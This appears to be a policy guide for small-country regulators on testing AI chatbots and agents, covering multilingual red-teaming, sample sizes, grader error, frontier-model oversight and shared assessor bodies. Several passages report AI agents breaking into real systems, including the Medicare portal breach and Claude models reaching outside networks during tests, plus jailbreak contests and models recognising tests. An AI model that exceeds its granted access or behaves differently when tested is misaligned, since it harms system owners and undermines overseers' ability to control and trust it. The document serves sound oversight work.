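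The client was MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons had found that its main suppliers relied on machine translation and a layperson's knowledge of India. Tattle saw a sample of another supplier's Hindi prompts, several of which were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people and were written in very formal Hindi. Tattle's own experts wrote prompts about caste, religion and relations within Indian families. They also noticed that models sometimes referred people in distress to services in other countries. The benchmark's rules count such a reply as safe, although it doesn't help someone in Delhi.

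Tattle had no time or money for the experts to review one another's prompts. A small team should make time for this, because another speaker of the language can spot near-duplicates and sentences that no patient would type.

Adapting an existing test can take as much work as writing a new one. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) describes two people and then asks, for example, which of them is bad with money, when the text gives no way of knowing. A biased model picks the person from the stereotyped group. The original has no questions about caste. According to Dias, evaluators making an Indian version checked the question templates by hand and had annotators confirm that each one made sense in India. Before they could test a model, they also translated the templates into seven languages, had human translators correct the result and devised new measures.

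A team working in Swahili can start with the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the association of mobile operators. It contains 4,216 prompts, a third of them in Swahili. The organisers chose the prompts from more than 42,000 submitted by 320 people, keeping only those that repeatedly made a model fail, so a chatbot will probably fail more often on them than in ordinary use. UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) is a free introduction for beginners, with examples about online violence against women. Its licence lets anyone translate and adapt it.

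### Running the prompts and grading the replies

Microsoft advises testers to explore by hand before they measure systematically. A day or two of unscripted conversation with the chatbot will suggest weaknesses to add to the list. The team should then settle on a fixed set of prompts, start a new conversation for each one, and save the full reply with the date and the chatbot's version.

A single run can miss a fault because the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a leak the next, as IMDA saw in 2026. If a prompt causes a harmful reply one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and ten runs still have a 35% chance. Running many different prompts once each gives a better estimate of how often the chatbot fails overall than repeating fewer prompts. Repeats are worth the time for the 50 or so prompts where a failure could kill someone.

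Two people who speak the language should grade each reply separately, and neither should have written the prompt. In Singapore's first challenge, the testers submitted 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators rejected about 40% of them. Narrow questions reduce such disagreements. "Did the reply tell the patient to go to hospital now?" is easier to answer than "Was the reply safe?" Graders also need a separate label for nonsense, which may do no harm but does not show that the safeguards work. In the joint test, for example, one Telugu reply drifted into English and invented facts about a film star.

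### How many prompts are enough

If 300 independent prompts produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for similar prompts is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 acceptable replies would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. For a different number of prompts, again with no failures, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts.

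This only works if the prompts differ in substance. Thirty questions, each spelled ten ways, are closer to 30 tests than to 300.

Comparing two languages takes more prompts. The last column of the table shows how likely a team is to find a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, when the chatbot fails on 5% of prompts in English and 10% in Swahili.

| Prompts per language | Upper limit if none fail | Chance of detecting 5% against 10% |
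|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 27% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 48% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 77% |

With 100 prompts per language, the team would probably not detect that Swahili speakers get twice as many harmful replies. Four hundred per language is a reasonable target. Measuring a separate failure rate for each harm takes several hundred prompts per harm, which few small teams can manage.

### What an automated grader does to the result

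Many testers use a second language model to grade the replies. In the joint test, the model's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four languages, including Swahili. In the most common type of disagreement, the reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the model graded it as acceptable.

Suppose 20 of 400 replies (5%) are harmful. A grading model that catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will flag 16 of the 20, plus 19 of the 380 safe replies. The team would see 35 flags, or 8.75%, and more than half of them would be wrong. If it knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

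- Observed rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-flag rate × (1 − true rate))
- True rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the true rate is (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 5%.

The correction does not recover the precision lost to the grader's errors. If the true rate in Swahili is 10%, this grader will flag 12.5% of replies. The measured gap between the languages shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.75, and the chance of detecting it with 400 prompts per language falls from 77% to about 41%.

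The team would also need people to measure the grader's two error rates in each language. In this example, the grader passes 365 replies, only four of them harmful. Someone who checked 100 of the 365 would find about one harmful reply, which is too few to estimate how many the grader misses. Having people grade every reply is simpler for a test of this size. At two minutes each, one person can grade all 400 replies in about 13 hours.

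### Reporting and retesting

The report should give the number of prompts and failures for each language and type of harm, with a few typical replies. Prompts that reliably make the chatbot fail should go to the supplier privately, with a deadline for fixing the faults.

The team should hide some of its prompts from the supplier, as it would hide some past cases. MLCommons keeps the prompts for its official test private, and a small team can do the same with a third of its list. After the supplier says it has fixed the chatbot, the team runs the full list again and adds some new prompts. If the chatbot passes the prompts that the supplier saw but fails the hidden ones as often as before, the supplier has probably fixed only the examples it saw.

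A promise to fix faults does not replace this retest. Ofcom cites a 2023 study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards, but the study found that five months later the chatbots produced as many false stories as before.

### When the system can also act

If the ministry's chatbot can book appointments or send messages, it is an agent, and the team has to check what it does as well as what it writes. The testing bodies behind the multilingual exercise tested agents in their next joint exercise, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in nine languages, with two grading models instead of one.

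Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for that exercise, and translated and graded the Swahili material. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A country that joins such an exercise gets practice in writing and grading, and it should also ask to run some of the tests. Adan and colleagues count three published joint exercises, and this is the latest.

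South Korea and Singapore then tested agents on routine office work, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new employees. Nobody attacked the agents. Each country ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the agent handled all data safely:

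| Model | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed | 57% | 35% |
| Larger, open | 36% | 14% |
| Smaller, open | 14% | 3% |

The ranking is the same in both countries, but the percentages differ widely because the two institutes set up the agents differently. A ministry can therefore compare suppliers if it tests them all with the same set-up, but it should not compare its own percentage with one from abroad.

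Competence and safety also need separate grades. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), two models completed the task in one scenario correctly in every one of Singapore's runs but never met all the safety conditions. In South Korea's runs, 82% of the weakest model's safety conditions never applied, because it failed before reaching the step where it could have leaked anything. Graders should mark such conditions "not tested" instead of "passed".

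The institutes gave their graders five to 15 yes-or-no conditions per task. Even so, people disagreed with the grading model on safety in 18% of the runs they checked. The institutes also replaced obviously fake names and addresses, because agents in earlier tests had tended to treat the scenario as artificial. A small team can use both methods, starting with three or four tasks and invented but believable patient records.

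### Tools and costs

The team does not need to buy software. The main free tools differ in how much programming they require.

| Tool | What it does | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet and the ordinary chat window | Stores prompts and replies that testers copy by hand | Careful record-keeping |
| Project Moonshot, from Singapore | Runs lists of prompts, including those from the multilingual joint test | Someone to install it and connect the chatbot, then little programming |
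| Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute | Runs tests that the team programs, including tasks for agents | Python programming |
| Petri, from Anthropic | Has one model hold long conversations with the tested model and another grade them | Some programming, and time to read the conversations |

A team with one engineer could try prompts in the chat window and then run its full list in Moonshot. Inspect is worth learning if the team expects to test agents regularly. Petri is useful for finding weaknesses nobody thought of, but its conversations change with the tested model's replies, so it is less suitable for comparing failure rates between languages. Swahili speakers would also have to check that its questions sound natural.

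The budget below is for 400 prompts in each of two languages. It assumes ten minutes to write a prompt, five to rewrite it in the other language, two to review it, and two minutes for each of two people to grade a reply.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Choosing harms and agreeing access | 8 |
| Writing and reviewing 800 prompts | 16 |
| Setting up and running the test | 4 |
| Grading 800 replies twice | 7 |
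| Analysis and report | 5 |
| Retest with 600 old and 200 new prompts | 12 |
| Total | 52 |

Pay makes up nearly all of the cost. Ofcom reports that Anthropic paid casual testers $15 to $20 an hour and that OpenAI reportedly paid experts about $100 an hour. At eight hours a day, the 52 days cost $8,320 at $20 an hour and $41,600 at $100. If the team already works for the state, local salaries are a better guide to the cost.

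Access to the model costs much less. The test, the retest and ten repeats of the 50 most serious prompts in both languages produce 2,600 replies. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text. If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $30, the bill is $156. The $30 is an assumption, which the team should replace with the supplier's current price. Some languages need several times as many tokens for the same sentence, but even five times as many would cost only $780. Dias warns that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, which is more likely for large benchmarks and for agents that take many steps per task.

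In Ofcom's own example, a social media company needs 12 people and 143 person-days to test a chatbot with 10,000 prompts. Ten of the 12 are technologists who spend five days running the test. The smaller budget is still more than the 40 days that the invented country allowed for an entire assessment, so its regulator could not do this for every chatbot. The regulator could save most of the 16 days spent writing prompts by using the same ones for similar systems. If it ran a single round with 300 Swahili prompts, halved the time for planning and set-up, and spent three days on the report, the work would take about 19 days.

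### What a clean result does not prove

A chatbot can pass a red-team test and still harm many people. If it gives harmful answers to 0.5% of questions, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 test prompts without a failure. At 100,000 questions a month, it would give about 500 harmful answers each month.

A clean result is also weak evidence that a system will withstand determined attackers. In a public contest in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models that were acting as agents, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). Even with a success rate that low, an attacker can keep trying for weeks and may need to succeed only once. One failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail, points out that showing a system is robust usually takes extensive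 positive evidence.

A chatbot could also pass by refusing to answer anything difficult. The ministry should include honest questions about sensitive subjects, such as contraception or suicidal thoughts, and count unhelpful refusals as a separate kind of failure.

The result also applies only to the version and languages that the team tested. If the ministry approves the chatbot, it can list these in the approval, along with the harms the team tested for, the number of prompts and the date. A hospital that later wants to use the chatbot in Somali will then know that the team did not test it in that language.

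## Overseeing frontier models the country cannot test itself

A small team can find out whether a health chatbot gives bad advice in Swahili, but it has little chance of finding out whether the underlying language model could help someone hack into an electricity company or make a biological weapon. That question arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build, mostly in the United States and China. Most governments have to rely on others to test these models and to tell them quickly when something goes wrong.

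### Why most countries cannot run the tests

Assessors test for dangerous capabilities to find out how much harm a model could do in skilled hands. To measure hacking ability, for example, they might build a simulated company network, give the model tools and let it attack the network many times. They need a version without safeguards, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the skill. They also need it before release if the result is to affect the release.

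The developer decides who gets such a version. Some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which any government can then download and test. But by then everyone else can download them too, and nobody can recall them.

Assessors also need knowledge that few countries have. To judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, they have to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and some of that knowledge is classified. A lack of computing power is probably the easiest gap to fill. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $200, running 50 tasks ten times each costs $100,000 for one version of a model. That is a lot for a small regulator, but a donor could pay it.

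If the country finds something alarming in a model, it can ban that model from its own market, but a developer that earns little there may accept the ban and release the model everywhere else.

Badly run tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government testers, has also reported an incident from its own cyber tests. A regulator with one engineer should not run such tests alone.

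### Europe's shortage of testers

The European Union has far more leverage than a small country. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, request access to their models and evaluate them. Stan reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The EU is still short of people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure of more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office. That figure comes from the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 were new, the unit would roughly double, but 38 is so close to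 36 that it may describe the same team.

Money and hiring are both obstacles. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's budget of €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's institute started with. At least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute that year. According to Transformer, even 160 people across the whole office might be too few. A country hiring its own frontier testers would compete with both employers and with the developers.

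### What developers and institutes publish

The developer's own report is usually the most detailed evidence available. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section sets out eight main claims, including that the models probably cannot do much harm covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, so a reader can see which claims the conclusion depends on. The company also lists weaknesses, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

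But the company decides what to test and which results should cause concern. The same report lists changes to two of Anthropic's risk thresholds, one for models that automate AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be justified, but a small regulator cannot easily judge whether they are. The public version of the report also has passages redacted.

A developer can also overlook problems in its own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four break-ins. Preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator helped it find the fourth, because it noticed, before the evaluator had read anything, that the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

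AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are more independent. Some have staff with security clearance, and developers have given them models before release. But their public reports must omit test details that would help a weapon maker, and may cover a different version from the one on sale. Institutes also choose what to test based on their own government's needs, so a report on attacks against well-defended company networks may be of little use to a ministry that runs ten-year-old servers.

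A more basic limitation of all these reports is that, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She wants the underlying evidence made public so that others can examine the reasoning. Until settled methods exist, "low risk" in a report is an expert opinion, and officials should ask what it is based on.

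### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

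The reviewers agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but that model will probably be more capable, so a regulator can't rely on limited abilities to keep it safe. The review came out three months after the date it covers, so a regulator should treat it as a judgement on those models only.

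The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry that read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes to the text in response to the company's comments.

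Access then improved in mid-October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic reportedly has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Closer access should produce better evidence, but reviewers who work in a company's offices depend on its goodwill to stay there.

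METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. Reviews can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected the company to revise the public version.

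Few developers have accepted this much scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the AI agents they use internally assessed. No Chinese developer took part, so a country whose hospitals use a Chinese model may have no comparable review to read.

An official with an hour for such a review should begin with the statement on access and redactions, which shows what the reviewers saw, who could change their text and whether hidden evidence affected the result. The official should then look for the reason for the conclusion and consider whether a new model would undermine it.

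### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password.

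The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

No Australian approval process would have caught this agent, because nobody had offered it for sale in Australia. Australia could only have learned of the break-in by detecting it or by being told. It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

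| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so the company may have found it slightly earlier. A duty to notify within three days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the first stage, which lasted until OpenAI searched back through billions of agent runs. To shorten that stage, the law would also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems.

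The government caused the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear. A small country can avoid much of this delay at little expense by publishing one address for AI incidents, having someone on call to read it, and listing in advance who must be told the same day.

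A notification duty that covered only deaths, injuries and serious disruption might not have applied to the breach, which injured nobody and apparently stopped no service. A better duty would cover unauthorised access to any computer system in the country.

### Five ways to get evidence and warnings

| Option | What the country gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the network of AI safety institutes | Test methods, practice and contacts | Access to unreleased models |
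| Agreement with a country that tests | Possibly unpublished findings and early warnings | Any means of making the partner share |
| Conditions on government purchases | Reports and notices about models the state buys | Information about all other models |
| Legal duty to notify incidents | Warnings, even about models not sold locally | Power over companies with no local business |
| International institution | Possibly verification on behalf of all its members | The institution, which does not exist yet |

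The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as founders. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published joint tests, including the language tests that Singapore ran, and papers on how to evaluate models. Longterm Wiki counts at least 11 members and puts their combined budget at $200–250 million, about $65 million of it British, but these are rough estimates. Kenya's membership suggests that a country can join without a large laboratory. Such a country mainly gains training and colleagues to consult, since membership does not oblige any developer to hand over a model.

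Bilateral agreements can extend to joint testing when both sides have testers. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A small country has less to trade, but it can offer speakers of languages the partner lacks and reports of incidents on its own networks. In return it should ask first for warnings, which take the partner little effort to provide. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but not to foreign governments.

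As with ordinary systems, a ministry can make it a condition of purchase that the supplier pass on the developer's safety report, name the model version and report incidents. The developer may refuse to change its standard contract for one small customer, which is another reason for small countries to buy together. A purchase contract would not have covered the Medicare agent, because the Australian government had not bought it.

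A notification duty covers such agents and requires no testing staff. It is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the country, but a developer that wants to sell to governments has a reason to comply and may already have promised to. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November 2026 to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something serious goes wrong. A national law can make that promise a legal duty by setting a deadline and naming the office to notify.

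The most ambitious option comes from Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

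The leaders of Kenya, Moldova, Singapore and South Africa were among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call, and about 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The text does not specify who would pay for the institution, whom it would employ or how it would get into a developer's offices. The United States and China did not join the call at its launch, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and without them an inspector would have few frontier developers to inspect. OpenAI has supported a different design, a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A small country gives up almost nothing by signing the call, but it should not plan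 its own oversight around an institution that may take years to appear.

### Frontier models or systems already in use

A serious objection to spending any time on frontier models is that assessors are needed for software already in use. This software decides who gets a benefit and which patient sees a doctor first, and the scarcity of published audits suggests that hardly anyone has checked it. In the invented country with six assessors, moving one to frontier models would take 200 days a year from other work, enough for five full assessments of systems such as the triage tool. Families who lose a benefit through a software error are also easy to identify, whereas a catastrophe caused by a frontier model is still a forecast.

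One reply is that the two kinds of system overlap. If 20 of the country's 50 new systems run on the same foreign model, a weakness in that model affects all 20, and assessors who examine each system separately may miss the common cause. The Medicare breach also shows that a frontier agent can reach a country's public systems without anyone there deploying it. And if the forecasts of catastrophe are even partly right, the harm would be far greater than that of a faulty benefits system.

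The reply is a convincing argument for paying attention to frontier models, but a much weaker one for testing them. A small country's tests would probably repeat what better-equipped testers had already done, and the developer could ignore the result. One assessor might spend ten days a year reading the main reports, ten working with the network and five keeping the incident contact ready. The total of 25 days is about 2% of the six assessors' time, and less than one full assessment takes.

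If the government has more money for frontier risks, it could hire a security engineer to look for holes in its own websites. The Medicare portal accepted commands from the public internet without a password, and closing a hole like that keeps out human intruders as well as AI ones.

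## Finding and training assessors

A regulator can employ its own assessors, borrow them from other public bodies and universities, pay private firms, or share assessors with neighbouring countries. These options differ most in how soon the assessors can help and who might influence their findings.

| Source | Cost | Time until useful | Independence | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Salaries all year, busy or not | One to three years, with training | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Good |
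| Sector regulators and universities | Low, if employers release people | Weeks or months | Good, unless they advised on the system or take the company's grants | Usually the best |
| Private firms | High daily rates, but only when needed | Weeks, for firms from abroad | Weak if the assessed company chooses and pays | Often poor in foreign firms |
| Body shared between countries | Low per country once it runs | Often more than five years | Hard for any one government or company to influence | Good for the region, weaker for each country |

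A staff assessor is cheap if there is enough work. One who costs $40,000 a year and works 200 days costs $200 a day. If a foreign specialist charges $2,000 a day, hiring saves money once the regulator needs that skill for more than 20 days a year. It will need an engineer for much longer than that, but it may not need a paediatrician for that long and can borrow one from a hospital.

Sector regulators and universities can usually help soonest. A medicines regulator already has inspectors who know how to question a company and write a report that holds up on appeal. Dias reports that universities and civil society groups struggle to get public money for assessing AI, so a regulator that relies on them should pay for their time. It should also ask who funds a university department, because one that depends on a bank's research grants may not want to fail the bank's credit-scoring software.

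Private firms that sell AI assurance are plentiful in a few rich countries. A 2024 British government study, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite, found 524 in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists. Such a firm may have little audit experience. In a 2022 survey they also cite, only 37% of self-described practitioners of algorithm auditing had ever taken part in an audit. Before signing a contract, the regulator should ask for finished reports and find out whether the people who wrote them will do the work.

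### An accreditor that 14 countries share

The Southern African Development Community Accreditation Service (SADCAS) serves 14 countries, including Botswana, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. It accredits laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers, which in turn assess products. SARDC describes it as the first accreditor to serve several economies, and says the Gulf, West Africa and the Caribbean have used it as a benchmark.

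Customers pay for most of SADCAS's work. In the year to March 2025, it took in 42.5 million pula (roughly $3 million), 15% of it from governments and other grants (SADCAS, *2024/25 Annual Report*, 2026). In one earlier year the share was 39%. In its plan for 2022 to 2027, SADCAS projected a total deficit of $1.96 million, which member states would help to cover (SADCAS, 2024). If the member states split the whole deficit equally, each would pay $28,000 a year, less than the $40,000 assumed above for a single assessor.

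Governments contribute money but do not decide which laboratories pass. Registered assessors examine each laboratory and make a recommendation, and an approvals committee decides. Officials in each country's trade ministry or standards bureau find customers and handle the paperwork.

SADCAS began work in October 2009, 13 years after experts in the region proposed it. According to SADC (2021), about ten years went into designing the model and winning over the region's governments and the international accreditation organisations. South Africa's accreditor trained SADCAS's staff and assessors under a twinning agreement, and Germany's metrology institute paid for the peer evaluation. SADCAS gained international recognition for testing and calibration in November 2015, for medical laboratories in 2017 and for product certification in 2023.

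Distance and language still limit SADCAS. Travel and subsistence normally make up 45–60% of the cost of an accreditation, so it trains assessors in the countries with the most customers and does some assessments remotely. Of the 208 technical assessors it describes, 13 can work in French and seven in Portuguese, although it serves the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola and Mozambique. Cash is also a concern. By March 2025, customers and others owed SADCAS nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and its operations had used more cash than they brought in.

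### A medicines agency that needed a treaty

The African Union adopted the treaty for the African Medicines Agency in February 2019. The agency needed 15 ratifications before it could exist (Health Policy Watch, *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*), and it started work in Kigali only in October 2025. A year later, 34 of the union's 55 members had ratified the treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026), most recently Nigeria (Obinna, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*, 2026).

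Delese Mimi Darko, the agency's director general, told Adepoju (2026, *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*) that ratification was delayed because it has to pass through parliaments and attorneys general, and because some national regulators feared that the agency would take over their authority. She tried to reassure them by writing the agency's five-year strategy with the regulators' heads. The agency also limits itself to vaccines, complex products and products of public health importance, and leaves products such as paracetamol to national regulators.

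National regulators supply the experts for the agency's technical committees. The agency issues a scientific opinion or recommendation, and national regulators remain responsible for checking that the product entering the country is the one the agency reviewed. By law, the agency can effectively work only with countries that have ratified the treaty. As of July 2026, South Africa, which has one of the continent's stronger regulators, had not ratified it.

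The African Medicines Agency's member states set their own contributions to its budget. Each owes $100,000 in seed funding, and Seychelles promised twice that, according to TND News Uganda (2026). If all 34 paid $100,000, the agency would have $3.4 million. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received €10 million from the EU to help set up the African agency, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. When Adepoju interviewed Darko, the African agency had not published a detailed budget.

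SADCAS was slow to set up, even though its founders avoided a round of ratifications by registering it as a non-profit company in Botswana under an existing trade protocol. Countries that want to share AI assessors soon should therefore start with something smaller than an institution. If six countries each need a statistician for 30 days a year, they could share one for 180 days, which is nearly a full-time job. If the statistician costs $40,000 a year, each country would pay less than $7,000. An exchange of letters between the regulators might be enough, as long as they agree on who employs the statistician and whose cases come first.

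### Regional plans for AI

No regional organisation in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia appears to have set up a shared body of AI assessors. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a declaration the next year announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and AI companies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe both without mentioning shared assessors. They also describe Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions in 15 Latin American countries are building together. These institutions could also share test data and staff who know how to use it.

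Southeast Asia is probably the region closest to sharing assessors between countries. ASEAN's guide on AI governance includes a common template for assessing risks, and Singapore's national AI programme has built SEA-HELM, a set of tests in several of the region's languages. In 2025 ASEAN governments backed plans for a regional AI safety network. A shared template and tests would make it easier for a Malaysian assessor to work in Laos, though someone would still have to employ them.

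Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that regional accreditors fill part of the gap. SADCAS could accredit certifiers of AI management systems, but its international recognition covers neither AI nor information security. It would have to find assessors who understand AI and then pass another peer evaluation. Even then, a hospital in Malawi would have a local certifier of company procedures but nobody to test its triage tool.

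### When the assessed company pays

A company that chooses and pays its own assessor can hire a different one next year, and both of them know it. Even an honest assessor may therefore describe a serious fault as minor, or agree to leave the hardest tests out of the contract.

Accreditors face a milder version of the same problem. SADCAS gets its main income from the laboratories and certifiers it judges, and some also buy its training courses. It therefore gives no specific advice in those courses, leaves accreditation decisions to a committee and undergoes a peer evaluation about every four years.

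The regulator can choose who assesses an AI system instead of leaving the choice to the company. It keeps a list of qualified assessors, removes those with a conflict of interest and draws one at random. The company pays a fixed fee into a fund, which pays the assessor whatever the result. The best evidence for this approach is the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly under a similar system. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show which change mattered most. Random choice also achieves little in a country with only two qualified firms, especially if one of them helped build the AI system being assessed.

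Repeat checks work even when the list of assessors is short. Suppose an assessor does 20 assessments a year, four of them badly, and the regulator rechecks a random 10%. The regulator has about a 34% chance of picking at least one bad assessment in the first year and 72% over three years. In the earlier workload example, which had 50 new systems, the regulator would do five rechecks a year. At ten days each, they would take 50 days, about 4% of the six assessors' available working time. The rechecker should run the system again, because a careless report can look complete.

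Assessors can be made to pay damages for a bad assessment, but this can take years. A French appeal court found the certifier of the PIP breast implants negligent 11 years after the authorities stopped sales of the implants. A small assessment firm may have closed by then, so the regulator should require insurance. Insurers will charge more to cover AI assessments while they have few past claims to go by, and this could drive out the local firms that the country wants to develop.

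Publication costs the least, but the company should not control it. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software for bias every year and publish a summary. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research that found that fewer than 5% of covered employers published one, and that those that did reported acceptable results. Some of the other employers may have decided that the law did not apply to them, while others may have withheld bad results. Outsiders cannot tell these groups apart.

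An AI regulator could require companies to register each assessment before it begins, and then publish the result itself. If a company tried three assessors and only the third passed its system, the public register would show two unfinished entries. Medical journals introduced a similar rule in 2005, when editors began requiring researchers to register clinical trials in advance if they wanted to publish the results. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share with a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Treatments and research methods also changed over that time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

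### Singapore's 2025 pilot

Singapore tried to create a market for AI testing before it had a law requiring any. In February 2025, its communications regulator, IMDA, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary started a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The firms tested whole applications already in use. IMDA wanted the pilot to help shape future standards and expand the market for third-party testing at home and abroad.

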